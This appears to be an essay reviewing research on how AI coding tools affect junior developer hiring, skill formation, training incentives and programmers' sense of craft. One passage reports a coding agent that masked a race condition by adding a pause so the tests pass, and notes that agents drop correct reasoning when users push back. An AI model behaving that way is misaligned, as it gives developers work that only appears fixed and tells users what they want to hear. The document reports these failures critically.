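Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (2026), in *Canaries, Interest Rates, and Timing*, replied that the jobs most exposed to AI tend to be less sensitive to interest rates than other jobs. Construction, for example, is very sensitive to rates and barely exposed to AI. The gap also kept widening long after rates had peaked.

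To account for the hiring boom, Brynjolfsson and colleagues excluded technology firms and all computer occupations, and the gap remained. The technology industry's troubles are therefore unlikely to explain the whole pattern. But this test can't show why young developers' employment fell, because it removes them from the data. The researchers attribute that "precipitous decline" to several factors.

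Timing is a more serious difficulty. *AI-exposed jobs deteriorated before ChatGPT* (2026) states the objection in its title, and Brynjolfsson and colleagues partly accept it. In their most cautious analysis, they compared young people in exposed jobs with other workers at the same firm in the same month, to cancel out anything affecting the whole firm. With this comparison, the decline became significant only in 2024. They think other factors at least partly caused the earlier losses. In the August revision, estimates of this kind pointed the same way but varied more with the details of the method.

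The gap also shrinks when they account for education. Exposed jobs employ many graduates, and graduates in general have had a hard time. The Economic Policy Institute's *Class of 2026* attributes much of their difficulty to low hiring across the economy, and notes that high-tech industries have weakened after growing at a historically rapid pace in the early 2020s. If a weak market for graduates is the main problem, some of what looks like an effect of AI would have happened anyway.

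Public data give a milder picture. *Young Workers in Jobs Exposed to Generative Artificial Intelligence* (2026) made a similar comparison using the Current Population Survey, the official monthly survey of households. It found that young workers in exposed jobs had fallen behind other young workers by roughly an eighth, after adjusting for the same comparison among older people. Yet the number of young people in exposed jobs had hardly changed, and the size of the gap depended on how the researchers combined the figures. According to *Generative AI and the Reorganization of Labor Demand* (2026), Chandar's earlier work with the same survey found no systematic difference between more and less exposed occupations.

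The difference between the payroll records and the national surveys may matter less for programmers, because Brynjolfsson and colleagues traced it mainly to education, health care and public administration, which are not among developers' main employers. The fall in young developers' employment is probably real. It is uncertain how much of the fall AI caused, but the case for blaming AI is much stronger for the period since 2024 than for the two years before.

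### Firms that adopt AI

*Generative AI as Seniority-Biased Technological Change* (Hosseini and Lichtinger, 2025) looks for AI's effect by comparing firms that use it with firms that don't. It uses LinkedIn résumés and job advertisements covering about 65 million workers at more than 280,000 American firms. It counts a firm as an adopter if the firm had advertised at least one job for someone to build generative AI into its work. By March 2025, 10,433 firms had done so. They were less than 4 percent of the firms but had about 16 percent of the jobs.

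Until 2022, junior employment followed the same trend at adopters and at other firms. From early 2023 it fell at the adopters relative to the others, and after six quarters it was about 9 percent lower. Senior employment continued on its earlier trend.

Hosseini and Lichtinger also compared the change in junior jobs with the change in senior jobs inside each firm, to check whether adopters had simply had a bad year. A bad year would probably have reduced adopters' senior jobs by a similar amount relative to other firms. This comparison again showed a relative drop of about 9 percent in junior jobs at adopters.

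The hiring boom could still have distorted the result, because about half of the adopters were in the information industry or professional services, where hiring had risen and fallen most sharply. But the decline remained when the study compared juniors at adopters with juniors at other firms in the same industry and quarter. The study also found no evidence that junior jobs at adopters were unusually sensitive to surprise changes in interest rates.

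As in the payroll study, the decline came from slower hiring. Fewer juniors left the adopting firms than before, and slightly more were promoted. These firms also dropped tasks that AI could do from their advertisements for junior jobs. The tasks most exposed to AI declined by 15 to 17 percentage points more than the least exposed. Advertisements for senior jobs showed no such change.

The decline began in the first quarter of 2023, which may be too early for AI to have caused it. ChatGPT was only a few months old and could do little of a junior programmer's job, and more than half of the adopters did not advertise for an AI specialist until 2024 or later. When Hosseini and Lichtinger tracked employment relative to each firm's own adoption date, junior employment began to fall about two quarters after adoption and was down 8 percent after two years, with no significant difference beforehand.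 This timing supports a link to AI, but an advertisement is a rough guide to when a firm started using it.

They suggest that firms cut back because they expected AI to do junior work soon, and hiring and training someone for a job that may not last is expensive. If this is right, the early losses reflect managers' expectations of AI rather than its abilities at the time, and hiring might recover at firms that expected too much. The data end before coding agents became common, so the study can't show whether those expectations have since come true.

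Some of the juniors whom adopters turned away may have found work at other firms. That would widen the gap without changing the total, so a 9 percent gap also doesn't mean that the country lost 9 percent of its junior jobs.

### The missing white-collar jobs

In November 2026 the Burning Glass Institute, which studies the labour market, and RAISE US, a group co-founded by the former US commerce secretary Gina Raimondo, published *Fewer Rungs, New Bridges*. According to Irwin and Brown's *1m+ missing jobs* (2026), the report estimates that the United States has 1.5 million fewer white-collar jobs than it should. White-collar employment has fallen by about 700,000 since April 2023, while the rest of the economy has added 4.4 million jobs. Like the two studies, the report finds that employers are hiring less rather than laying people off.

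The estimate compares actual white-collar employment, 31.9 million, with the roughly 33.4 million it would have reached if it had kept growing as it did from 2005 to 2019. This comparison can't separate the effect of AI from that of anything else that has changed since 2019. A slowdown in growth of about two-thirds of a percentage point a year, for some other reason, would explain the whole gap. The report's own researchers say higher interest rates and the end of the pandemic hiring boom may have contributed.

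Economists at the bank RBC think it is too early to declare that AI has caused a structural break. When computers and the internet spread, labour productivity grew by more than 3 percent a year. If firms were now producing as much as before with far fewer office workers, productivity should be surging again, but the latest growth figure RBC cites is 0.8 percent. This is a good objection to the claim that AI has already replaced 1.5 million people, but a weaker one to the idea that firms have stopped hiring because of what they expect AI to do.

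The decline in entry-level work is also smaller than the report's headline suggests. In industries that use AI widely, the entry-level share of job postings in the year to June 2026 was 3 to 8 percent below its average since 2021. If that average were 25 percent, for example, the share would have fallen to between 23 and 24 percent.

In software the change may have been much bigger. Allwork.Space's *New Survey Finds More Than Half Of Graduates Are Underemployed* (2025), an article on earlier Burning Glass research, reported that the entry-level share fell from 43 to 28 percent. Both results could be right, because an average that includes the recent bad years makes the latest year look less unusual.

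### Tax rules, offshoring and other countries

Programmers often blame a change in American tax law. From 2022, firms had to deduct the cost of developing software over five years instead of all at once. A start-up that took in $1 million and spent all of it on programmers could deduct only $100,000 in the first year, so it owed tax on $900,000 despite making no profit. In 2025, Congress restored the immediate deduction for work done in the United States.

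The rule gave firms a reason to employ fewer developers just as ChatGPT arrived. But it raised the cost of experienced developers as well as beginners, and the number of older developers grew. The rule also can't easily explain why employment fell among young customer service representatives, or why the gap in the payroll records kept widening after Congress reversed the rule. It could still account for some of the early decline, because a firm short of cash might have stopped recruiting beginners first.

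Offshoring is harder to rule out. If a company starts using AI while moving its junior programming jobs to India, its American records will show junior jobs disappearing and senior jobs surviving. Comparing juniors with seniors inside the firm doesn't help, since offshoring would affect them differently too. Brynjolfsson and colleagues found that their gap remained after they allowed for remote work. This partly addresses offshoring, because jobs that people can do from home are also the easiest to move abroad. The projection behind the missing white-collar jobs can't detect either offshoring or the tax change.

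Evidence from other countries helps a little to separate AI's effect from other causes. SIEPR, an economic research institute at Stanford, cites studies that found similar damage to the hiring of young, AI-exposed workers in Britain, where American tax law does not apply. But interest rates were also rising in Britain in 2022, so they remain a possible explanation. *Who Will Become the Next Senior?* (2026) reports that large technology companies in South Korea have largely suspended open recruitment of junior software engineers and now hire experienced people as needed. This fits the American pattern, but there is no comparison group to show how much of the change is due to AI.

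### Do employers pay more for craft?

None of these figures measures craftsmanship. Payroll records contain a person's age, job and pay, and résumés contain job titles. A "senior engineer" may write beautiful code, or may have the title because of long service, knowledge of the business or skill at managing people. If firms prefer senior engineers, they could be paying for any of these.

The nearest thing to direct evidence comes from the August revision by Brynjolfsson and colleagues, which separates codified knowledge, which people can write down and teach from textbooks, from tacit knowledge, which comes from practice and from working with experienced people. Employment fell among young workers in occupations that depend heavily on codified knowledge, and rose among experienced workers in those that depend more on tacit knowledge. Much of craft is tacit. For example, a programmer learns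 that three numbers in different files are the same threshold by working on the program. But the result compares whole occupations, so it can't show whether careful programmers are doing better than careless ones with equal experience.

Job advertisements show a similar pattern. US listings for software jobs have risen by 15 percent, led by senior and AI-related roles, according to Tech Times UK's *Is the Entry-Level Tech Job Dying?* (2026). Hosseini and Lichtinger found that the tasks AI can do were disappearing from junior advertisements but not from senior ones. They also found no sign that juniors were taking over work that seniors used to do, as might happen if AI made beginners more capable. Firms apparently still wanted experienced people for the harder work, at least up to early 2025.

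Pay provides less support for the idea that craft has become more valuable. If experienced programmers were getting scarcer relative to demand, employers should be bidding up their wages. But Brynjolfsson and colleagues found that firms were adjusting employment, not base pay. Employers may be paying more in bonuses and shares, which the researchers did not observe.

In official figures for May 2025, the best-paid tenth of developers earned more than $214,670 and the lowest-paid tenth less than $82,460. Developers at software publishers had a median of $164,550, about $32,500 more than those at firms that design computer systems for clients. Differences between industries, cities and levels of responsibility could explain much of this spread, and a single year's figures can't show whether any extra pay for skill has grown.

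The Bureau also separates software developers, who design programs, from computer programmers, who write, modify and test code. Programmers had median pay of $100,390, about a quarter less than developers. *Who Will Become the Next Senior?* cites a 27.5 percent fall in programmer employment between 2023 and 2025, which probably refers to this narrower occupation. If so, demand has fallen mainly for people hired to turn other people's designs into code. That would fit the view that AI substitutes for coding work but complements design work. However, many people in both occupations do some of each, and a firm can move someone between the categories by changing a job title.

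Demand for related jobs suggests that employers are not looking for more polish. Since the start of 2023, openings for product managers, who decide what a product should do, have risen 56 percent, compared with 43 percent for engineers. Rachitsky also reports that demand for designers is at a record low. Designers are responsible for quality that customers can see, and if firms are cutting back on design, they are unlikely to be spending more on quality that customers can't see. But AI may have made designers' work cheaper too, in which case firms could be getting as much polish as before from fewer people.

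Interviews would reveal more about what employers value. A firm might look for judgment by asking candidates to find the faults in an agent's pull request, or for speed by asking them to build a working app in an hour with AI. Payroll and résumé data record whom a firm hired but not how it chose them, so they can't show which kind of interview is becoming more common.

Demand for people to repair AI-written systems is equally hard to see in these statistics. The Bureau's description of a software developer covers design, upgrades, maintenance and testing, and does not distinguish building a new product from repairing a vibe-coded one. A company that needed such repairs would probably advertise for an ordinary senior engineer. More of these advertisements could therefore mean that AI-written code is causing expensive problems, or that it is working well and firms want experienced people to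 produce more of it.

A better test would compare the pay of programmers with the same title at the same firm. Code review records can identify those whose changes need few corrections in review and little repair later. If their pay has risen faster than their colleagues' since agents arrived, employers are paying more for craft. If it hasn't, employers probably prefer senior staff for some other reason.

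## Which programming skills are still needed, and how will people learn them?

Employers still want experienced programmers, but job titles don't show which skills employers are paying for. Watching programmers work is more informative. In *Professional Software Developers Don't Vibe, They Control*, Huang, Reyna and colleagues (2025) observed 13 experienced developers using coding agents on tasks the developers had chosen. They also asked 99 others, with nearly 13 years' experience on average, which tasks suited agents. The table shows how many respondents called each task suitable or unsuitable.

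| Step | Task | Suitable | Unsuitable |
|---|---|---|---|
| Specifying | Business rules and other work that needs knowledge of the field | 2 | 15 |
| Designing | High-level plans, such as a program's architecture | 13 | 23 |
| Writing | Small, simple tasks | 33 | 1 |
| Writing | Following a well-defined plan | 28 | 2 |
| Writing | Complex tasks | 3 | 16 |
| Writing | Fitting new code into existing or old code | 3 | 17 |
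| Checking | Writing tests | 19 | 2 |
| Checking | Reviewing code | 7 | 4 |
| Running | Deployment | 3 | 8 |

The answers date from August to October 2025 and come from people who followed AI projects on GitHub, who probably liked AI tools more than most developers did. The rows on writing code are now the most outdated. Charity Majors, a reliability engineer, estimates in *AI demands more engineering discipline. Not less* (2026) that AI has written code about as well as the median software engineer, at least for common patterns, since Claude Opus 4.5 came out in November 2025. The rewrites of Bun and GitHub's Copilot runtime show that agents can now handle large amounts of old code too, if they have thorough tests and an expert in charge.

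### From a request to a running program

Suppose an airline that uses the flight-delay program wants it to text passengers whose flights are late. Somebody must first decide whether to build this. An agent can suggest features and mock them up, but the firm's staff still have to judge which ones customers will pay for.

Copeland thinks this decision matters more than how anyone writes the code. He describes software development as a filter. A firm selects features, works out their details and then builds them. It should discard a lot at each of the first two stages. In his drawing, one proposal in four survives selection, and half of its requirements survive the next stage.

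Suppose a team builds ten features a quarter, and five turn out to be worthless. If agents double its speed, it will build ten useful features and ten worthless ones, and will have to maintain all twenty. If it keeps its old speed but replaces the worthless features with useful ones, it will also have ten useful features, but only those ten to maintain.

Copeland's evidence is his own career, but figures showing that new apps multiplied while their total use stayed flat also support his view. AI coding weakens his argument in one respect, because a team that can't tell whether a feature is worthless can now build a rough version and find out. AI coding may also make people worse at refusing features, because managers have less reason to cut a list when they can have everything on it. Copeland recalls that cutting features used to be the only credible way to deliver faster, since sloppy code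 and skipped tests rarely saved time.

The next step is to specify exactly what the feature should do, including whether to text passengers at three in the morning and what to do if the delay shrinks after the text has gone out. An agent can list such questions and draft a specification, but the right answers depend on the airline and its passengers. The developers whom Huang and colleagues observed were careful at this step. One wrote a long prompt that named the keys the new feature should respond to and the data it should save, then told the agent to do only the first step. Two others had plans of about 70 steps and never let an agent carry out more than six at once.

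Someone must then choose a structure. The program could send each text when it updates a flight time, or put the texts in a queue so that a fault at the phone company can't hold up the updates. Either design works on a normal day. Agents can propose both and explain the trade-off, but experienced developers want the final say. All 11 of the observed developers who were building something new controlled the design by writing the plan themselves, revising the agent's draft or having the agent polish theirs.

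Meiklejohn (2026), in *Software Engineering Is Becoming Civil Engineering*, expects the profession to split between product managers, who will use AI to add features such as a new type of notification, and engineers, who will design a platform on which such additions can't accidentally break the payment system. Hilton (2026), in *From Stonemasons to Carpenters*, also compares software development to construction. His grandfather built concrete bridges in California but was a carpenter by trade, because most of the work was making the wooden moulds for the concrete. Hilton thinks developers used to resemble stonemasons, who placed every stone, and now resemble these carpenters, with tests, documentation and guardrails as the moulds that make an agent's code come out right.

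Hilton points out that a builder pours concrete only once, whereas a developer can improve the mould and have an agent generate the code again. Mistakes in software are therefore easier to correct. But a mould shapes concrete more completely than tests shape code. Code can pass every test and still fail in cases the tests don't cover, as users of the new Bun discovered.

Agents can write nearly all the code for a feature like the text messages, along with most of its tests. Checking the result is harder to hand over. *Redefining the Software Engineering Profession for AI*, by Mark Russinovich and Scott Hanselman of Microsoft, gives an example. A program was crashing because of a race condition, a fault that appears only when two parts of a program run in the wrong order. The agent inserted a short pause, which can make the crash rare enough for the tests to pass but leaves the fault in place.

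With such a fault, the flight-delay program might occasionally send passengers the old departure time, most likely on a busy day when many flights are late. A beginner might well accept the pause as a fix. When the two engineers challenged their agent, it abandoned its faulty reasoning, but they warn that agents also abandon correct reasoning when a user objects. Questioning an agent is therefore of limited use to someone who doesn't already understand the problem.

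Nine of the observed developers were working in their own field and carefully reviewed every change the agent made. Three were working outside their field and mostly judged the agent's work by whether the program behaved properly.

It is unclear whether people are checking code more or less than they used to. In *3100 Opinions on Code Review in an AI World*, Agarwal, Miller and colleagues (2026) found that more than half of the agent-written pull requests merged in public GitHub projects in mid-2025 had no human review. By early 2026 the share had fallen towards 14 percent, the usual figure for human-written changes. Over a similar period, human review became less common at the company that He and colleagues studied. The GitHub figure may also overstate how much checking happens, because in 40 percent of cases the only reviewer was the developer who had assigned the agent the work.

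Finally, someone has to release the feature, notice if it goes wrong and withdraw it if necessary. Agents can watch for faults and help trace them, but the firm's staff decide how much risk to take with a live system. Majors thinks releasing and running software now needs more discipline. Code used to take a lot of work to produce, so programmers looked after it, and they came to understand a system mainly by writing it. Now that they can throw code away and generate it again with almost no effort, they will not gain that understanding.

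She compares this to a change in how engineers run servers. They used to maintain each machine by hand, but later they replaced faulty ones with fresh copies made from a written definition. They no longer had to look after individual servers, but they did have to get the definition right. If code goes the same way, engineers will focus their care on tests, release procedures and tools for observing what the program does in use.

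Majors and Copeland disagree less than their titles suggest. Both think the lines of code matter less than programmers believe. A firm could follow Copeland's advice about what to build and still need Majors's discipline to run it safely. It will need more of that discipline with each feature it fails to reject.

### Who gets more done with AI?

If judgment is what people still contribute, experienced programmers should gain more from AI than beginners. In *Who is using AI to code?*, Daniotti, Wachs and colleagues (2025) trained a program to recognise AI-written Python functions. To produce examples, they had one AI model describe a human-written function in English and another write a new function from the description. They then compared each developer's output during periods of heavier and lighter AI use.

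The final version of the study, published in *Science*, covers about 160,000 developers in the United States and five other countries. Less experienced programmers used AI for 37 percent of their code and experienced ones for 27 percent, according to Complexity Science Hub's *AI is already writing almost one-third of new software code*. AI had raised output by an estimated 3.6 percent by the end of 2024, and almost all of the gain went to experienced programmers.

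These data end in early 2025, before agents were common, and cover only public Python projects. By contrast, *When the Scaffold Stays On* (Yao, 2026) summarises three experiments at large firms in which an AI assistant helped less experienced developers most. Beginners at a firm usually get suitable tasks and colleagues who correct their work, while those on public projects may have neither. That could explain the difference, but nobody has tested it.

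### What people learn when AI helps

An AI assistant can help a beginner finish a task without helping them learn from it. Shen and Tamkin (2026) tested this for Anthropic in *How AI Impacts Skill Formation*. They gave 52 programmers two small tasks using Trio, a Python library for running several jobs at once, which none of them had used before. Half could ask a chat assistant for help, including complete solutions. Everyone then took a quiz without AI.

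The AI group scored about four points lower on average out of 27, which Shen and Tamkin report as a 17 percent gap. The AI group was not significantly faster, because some people spent up to 11 minutes writing questions for the AI. The score gap was widest on questions about debugging and narrowest on questions about reading code. People without AI ran into more errors and had to fix them, which is probably how they learned to debug. The result is more convincing because Anthropic sells AI coding tools and would presumably have preferred a different result.

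Scores within the AI group depended heavily on how people used the assistant:

| Use of the assistant | People | Average quiz score | Average time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Asked only for code | 4 | 39% | 19.5 min |
| Asked questions at first, then only for code | 4 | 35% | 22 min |
| Repeatedly had the AI find and fix errors | 4 | 24% | 31 min |
| Asked only about concepts | 7 | 65% | 22 min |
| Asked for code with explanations | 3 | 68% | 24 min |
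| Took the code, then asked questions to understand it | 2 | 86% | 24 min |

The groups are tiny and people chose their own approach, so keener learners may have asked better questions. But the people who asked only about concepts took barely longer than those who asked only for code, which suggests that employees can learn without working much more slowly. Shen and Tamkin expect agents to do more harm than their chat assistant did, because agents let users think even less.

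A later experiment found a similar pattern among students. *Your Programming Students' Cognition with ChatGPT* (Bergh, Vassar and colleagues, 2026) analysed 55 undergraduates who solved three problems in C with either ChatGPT or an ordinary web search. The ChatGPT group scored 89 percent on the code, and the web search group scored 69 percent. On questions about the work immediately afterwards, the ChatGPT group scored lower, with 41 percent against 53 percent. Two days later the scores were 39 and 52 percent. Both groups forgot little in those two days, so the ChatGPT users seem to have taken in less to begin with. However, some questions covered details of the students' own solutions, which a student could forget and still be able to program.

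Results from longer courses are less clear. *A meta-analysis of the effect of generative AI on productivity and learning* (Maier, Gunzenhäuser and colleagues, 2026) combined ten studies with 1,069 participants and found no significant effect on exam results. The results varied with whether students could use AI in the exam, which three of the studies allowed. The average therefore mixes what students had learned with what they could do with AI.

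The tool's design also matters. Yao cites an experiment in which high-school students with ordinary ChatGPT did 48 percent better in mathematics practice but 17 percent worse in an exam taken without it. A version that gave hints raised practice scores without lowering exam results. In a three-month trial, patent lawyers wrote better drafts with AI. When they later worked without it, the senior lawyers outperformed colleagues who had never had it. The juniors did no better on average, but more of them did either well or badly, perhaps because some had learned from the AI while others had relied on it to do the work.

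Yao looked for the same split among 10,419 users of Codeforces, a website for competitive programmers. The records don't show who used AI, so he looked for its likely traces, such as solving more problems at the first attempt. Most users with stronger traces improved slightly more slowly, by about 6 percent of the average gain. This did not clearly hold for those who had qualified for major contests that ban AI. Among recent entrants to one contest, a shift towards these habits was associated with better team scores. The traces are a rough guide to AI use, because people also solve more problems at the first attempt as they get better at programming. But the pattern fits the experiments and suggests that employers and teachers need some tests without AI to find out who has learned.

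### Who will pay to train beginners?

The economist Gary Becker observed that firms hesitate to teach skills that are valuable elsewhere, because a rival can hire the trained worker. Silicon Continent's *The AI Becker problem* explains that firms used to get round this by giving beginners useful routine work, which covered most of the cost of training them.

Suppose a junior programmer costs a firm 120 a year, including a mentor's time, and does routine work worth 110. The firm loses 20 over two years of training. After that, her work is worth 160 a year and she is paid 150, so the firm recovers its loss in two more years. Now suppose agents do most of the routine work, so her work during training is worth only 40 a year. The firm loses 160 and needs 16 years to recover it. Long before then, a rival that trained nobody could offer her 155 a year and still make a profit.

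Each firm therefore wants other firms to do the training. The programmer's blog emptysqua.re calls this a tragedy of the commons, because every firm draws on a pool of experienced people that none has reason to refill. Russinovich and Hanselman sum up the incentive as "Hire seniors, automate juniors".

The junior could solve the problem by accepting much lower pay, but she needs enough to live on. She can't easily borrow the money, because a lender can't repossess a skill. *Automation, AI, and the Intergenerational Transmission of Knowledge* (Ide, 2025) builds an economic model on these two limits. In the model, automating entry-level work raises output immediately but can slow later growth, even if the number of entry-level jobs stays the same. The best experts take on fewer beginners, so more beginners learn from weaker experts and later pass on weaker skills. The opposite happens if automation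 saves the best experts so much time that they can take on more beginners than before.

Whether training survives may depend on how much an expert adds to what AI can do alone. Garicano and Rayo (2025), in *Training in the Age of AI*, calculate that apprenticeships stay at least as profitable as before if a trained person using AI is worth more than *e*, or about 2.7, times what AI produces alone. If an agent alone produces work worth 100, a trained programmer using it must produce work worth at least 272. Below that level, experts have less to teach that AI can't already do, and further progress in AI could end apprenticeships.

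The market may partly correct itself. Friebel, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Pyramids, Diamonds, and Oscillations*, model firms that stop hiring juniors when AI makes their staff more productive. Some years later they run short of seniors and hire juniors in a rush. Those who left university during the freeze are a "lost cohort", while the next group has unusually good prospects. In the long run, the balance between the two levels depends only on how quickly people leave and learn:

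juniors per senior = share of seniors who leave each year ÷ (share of juniors who stay × share of juniors who qualify as seniors)

If 10 percent of seniors leave, 90 percent of juniors stay and 5 percent of juniors qualify, a firm needs about 2.2 juniors for each senior. That number falls to 1.1 if AI doubles the speed of learning and rises to 4.4 if AI halves it, as careless use might. Firms that let agents do their juniors' thinking could therefore need more juniors, unless AI also takes over the seniors' work.

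Some firms are trying to avoid the shortage. IBM planned to triple its graduate hiring in 2026 and give junior developers less routine coding and more work with clients, according to the business school IMD. Russinovich and Hanselman want firms to accept that juniors slow a team down at first. They propose that trained mentors each take three to five beginners for at least a year, and that the beginners use coding assistants that ask them questions before writing any code. Teams have commonly had about ten juniors per lead, so even if every lead became a mentor, a firm would have room for at most half as many juniors.

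### Can people learn to check code without writing it?

The training problem would be less serious if beginners could go straight to checking code, and there are some reasons to hope they can. In Shen and Tamkin's experiment, using AI harmed people's ability to read code least of the skills tested. Yao notes that chess players who trained with computers gained about 11 rating points a year, and that weaker players gained most. Hilton argues that developers could learn design faster because they now see the effects of a design decision almost at once, rather than after weeks or months.

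*The Rise of AI-Native Software Engineering* (2026), a review of research, recommends teaching judgment and verification directly. Short lessons can improve some skills. In *Prompt Coach* (2026), 15 professional developers wrote better prompts after an hour with an AI tutor, but writing a prompt is much easier than spotting a race condition. The study also didn't measure whether the improvement lasted or led to better code.

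Debugging is closer to what a reviewer does when an agent's code goes wrong, and it is the skill that suffered most when people used AI. Even experts may need to keep practising. Yao cites a study of doctors who began using AI to examine patients' bowels. When they then worked without AI, they found a growth in 22.4 percent of examinations, down from 28.4 percent before they started using it.

None of these studies compared people who had learned only to check code with people who had also learned to write it. Until one does, the safest assumption is that beginners need to write and repair some code themselves. They can practice on code that won't go into a product, but then somebody has to pay for work that earns the firm nothing.

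AI might instead take over the checking, and then firms would need few people who can do it. Majors warns that sceptics who doubted AI could write good code were wrong within a year, and that they have less excuse for doubting it will learn to validate code. *The AI Becker problem* describes a "supervision threshold", the level of skill a person needs to usefully oversee AI rather than compete with it. The threshold rises as AI improves, so a student who learns more slowly than AI improves may never reach it.

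Firms have to decide whether to train juniors before they know how far the threshold will rise. If a firm trains them and AI then takes over their work, the firm will have wasted a few years of wages and mentors' time. If it stops training them and AI review stops improving, it will need experienced people, who can't be trained quickly however much it spends, and its rivals will be looking for the same people.

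## Does programming lose its standing as a craft?

When AI writes the code, experienced programmers can lose work that many of them enjoyed and the respect their skill earned from other programmers, even if they keep their jobs and their pay. They can also lose one without the other. A programmer might still enjoy writing code by hand at weekends after colleagues have stopped being impressed by it. Another might win respect for directing agents and still badly miss writing code.

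In *The Craftsman*, Sennett (2008) describes craftsmen as people who do good work for its own sake, and he includes the programmers who improve the Linux operating system. Another of his examples is a visiting conductor who keeps rehearsing one passage until all the string players draw their bows at the same speed. The players are tired but exhilarated. The orchestra's manager is worrying about overtime, and the orchestra might be more likely to hire the conductor again if he watched the clock. Sennett thinks skill rewards such people emotionally by anchoring them in tangible reality and letting them take pride in their work.

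### What programmers miss

The best-known lament of 2026 is Nolan Lawson's *We mourn our craft*. Lawson, a web developer, expects programmers to miss "holding code in our hands and molding it like clay", working on a bug until two in the morning, and publishing a project and saying "I made this". He wrote that AI could already produce better code than he or his readers could, told doubters to wait six months, and expected programmers with mortgages to use it regardless of how they felt about it. Several readers replied that AI was nowhere near that good.

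Gergely Orosz's regret is partly about standing. In The Pragmatic Engineer's *The grief when AI writes most of the code*, he recalls spending years learning to write, read and debug complicated code, which gave him a valuable skill he could easily prove by writing code that worked. Working code is much weaker evidence of skill now that a beginner with an agent can produce it. Firms still need good judgment, but it is harder to demonstrate, because a wise decision to leave out a feature produces nothing to admire.

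Orosz also misses being "in the zone", and wonders whether thinking about larger problems while an agent writes the code will bring that feeling back. In *Perceived Differences in Activity and Experience*, Mali, Leinonen and Edwards (2026) analysed survey answers from 48 people, mostly software engineers, who rated 26 statements twice, once for programming with AI and once for programming without it. With AI, respondents reported less deep focus, less control over code and design, less talk with colleagues about technical problems, and more switching between tasks. Their ratings for writing, restructuring and fixing code hardly differed, so they mostly noticed changes in how the work felt and how they went about it.

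The differences were larger among the 34 people with at least five years' experience. These people have more to compare AI with, but they were rating work without it partly from memory, and people who volunteer for such a survey may have unusually strong feelings about AI. Mali and colleagues also cite Vella and Blincoe, who surveyed professional engineers twice, six months apart. The share who thought AI had worsened their mental load, their flow or the feedback they got from their work rose from 14 to 27 percent, though most still reported no such harm.

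One reader of Lawson's post was sad about losing the company of other programmers. The reader still uses Pinafore, an app that Lawson built for a network of independent social media sites, and once contributed a small button to it. Lawson reviewed the change, fixed it and credited the reader in the release notes. The reader could perhaps generate a similar app today, but would not have met Lawson by doing so, or learned from him what kind of developer to be. Maintainers will find it harder to welcome newcomers this way when agents send them more changes than they can read.

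### Who feels the loss?

Orchard (2026), in *Grief and the AI Split*, replied that programmers had always worked for different reasons. Some loved the craft and others wanted the result, but both had to write code by hand, so nobody could tell them apart. Orchard puts himself in the second group. He learned BASIC at seven because he wanted to make things happen on a screen. He feared that AI would end the puzzle-solving, but found that it had moved to the higher-level work of designing systems and directing the AI. He is grieving too, but for the open web and a career in web development that no longer feels secure.

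Dash (2026), in *What do coders do after AI?*, divides programmers by why they took up the work. The larger and quieter group wanted a stable, well-paid job. For the smaller group, coding is an "avocation" they also pursue on nights and weekends. Dash expects the first group to suffer most from layoffs, while the second may keep their jobs but no longer recognise the work. His division does not match Orchard's, because Orchard has programmed since childhood and yet cares most about the result.

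It also suggests some caution about the laments, because people who publish essays on what coding means to them mostly belong to Dash's smaller group. Someone who became a programmer to support a family probably worries more about layoffs than about flow, and is unlikely to publish an essay about either.

*The Split Isn't Between People, It's Between Tasks*, a reply to Orchard, argues that the same person may want to enjoy doing one task and be rid of the next. A survey of 481 programmers by Sergeyuk and colleagues, described by Mali and colleagues, provides some evidence for this. The programmers most wanted to hand over to AI the work they enjoyed least, such as writing tests, and were least willing to hand over new features, which they enjoyed most.

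AI is a relief to programmers if they can give it the drudgery and keep the rest, and Dash thinks many of them do feel relieved. He says AI takes over the drudgery in coding, whereas it takes over the soulful part of writers' and artists' work and leaves them the drudgery. But agents now write new features as readily as tests, and a manager may be wrong about which jobs are drudgery. In another study that Mali and colleagues cite, developers found fixing bugs more satisfying than their work in general.

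Programmers' feelings about AI therefore depend partly on who decides what to delegate. An open-source maintainer, writing in *Why craft-lovers are losing their craft* (2026), lives on grants and has no employer to compare their output with a colleague's. The maintainer writes the interesting code by hand, gives the repetitive parts to AI, and does not share Lawson's grief. Employees have less choice. *Who Will Become the Next Senior?* cites research by Feng, Yun and Wang, who found that junior developers' control over their work with AI depended more on company policy than on their own preferences.

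*The Psychological Costs of Artificial Intelligence Adoption in Software Engineering* (Alami, Paja and Tiwari, 2026) examines a large Danish software company a year after it began promoting AI. The company had appointed "AI ambassadors" and asked employees to assess themselves against an "AI maturity model". The 21 interviews found little opposition to AI, but some people had lost some of the meaning in their work, felt unsure of their identity as craftsmen, or were anxious about answering for code that AI had written. Interviews at one company can't establish how common these effects are, but they do show that people can accept AI and still experience them.

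### Is AI deskilling programmers?

Sociologists were asking who controls programmers' work long before AI could write code. In *Labor and Monopoly Capital* (1974), Braverman argued that employers split up skilled work, giving the planning to a few people and the routine execution to everyone else. *Labor, Capital, and Machine* (2026) summarises the theory as saying that this split reduces training and wages and cuts workers off from the process as a whole.

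Computing was one of Braverman's examples. In the 1940s and early 1950s, firms processed data on punched cards, and a skilled worker learned to run every machine in the room. Programming, which meant wiring a panel for each machine, was the most advanced part of the trade. When computers arrived, firms replaced this trade with a hierarchy of separate jobs, from systems analyst down to key punch operator. Programming divided into working out what a system should do and translating that plan into code. People could learn the coding job in a few months, and Braverman believed that most programmers had already sunk to that level.

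Kraft (1974), in *Pushing Professionalism*, thought programmers still had some control over their work because most managers couldn't tell a well-written program from a bad one and had to take what the programmer offered. He expected managers to regain control by breaking programming into ranked tasks and presenting the ranks as a professional career. In a 1977 book, he went further and called structured programming, which limits how programmers can arrange the steps of a program, the centrepiece of the effort to deskill them.

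Dijkstra (1978), in *A book review*, was scornful of Kraft's argument. As a leading advocate of structured programming he had a stake in the dispute, but his reply has held up well. He wrote that machines had taken over much of the clerical tedium and left the difficult parts. People also wanted computers to do more ambitious things, so programming now demanded more intellect than before. Decades later, *The Plot to Deskill Software Engineering*, a column in Communications of the ACM, concluded that most of Kraft's predictions had proved wrong, because software kept getting more complex and maintenance never became routine.

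Kraft's account of what employers wanted has better support. The historians Ensmenger and Aspray argue that many innovations in programming, including structured techniques, reflected companies' concerns about the supply, training and management of programmers. At the 1968 NATO conference that gave software engineering its name, Doug McIlroy complained that the industry had no catalogues of standard parts and called for mass-production techniques.

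AI has made some programming jobs more like factory work. According to *Does AI Make Programming Feel Like Factory Work?*, engineers at Amazon told the *New York Times* that managers had raised output goals and become less forgiving about deadlines, and some compared their jobs to warehouse work. When a project took a month or two, the programmer had time to think, and nobody could monitor that time. It disappears when an agent can finish the same project quickly.

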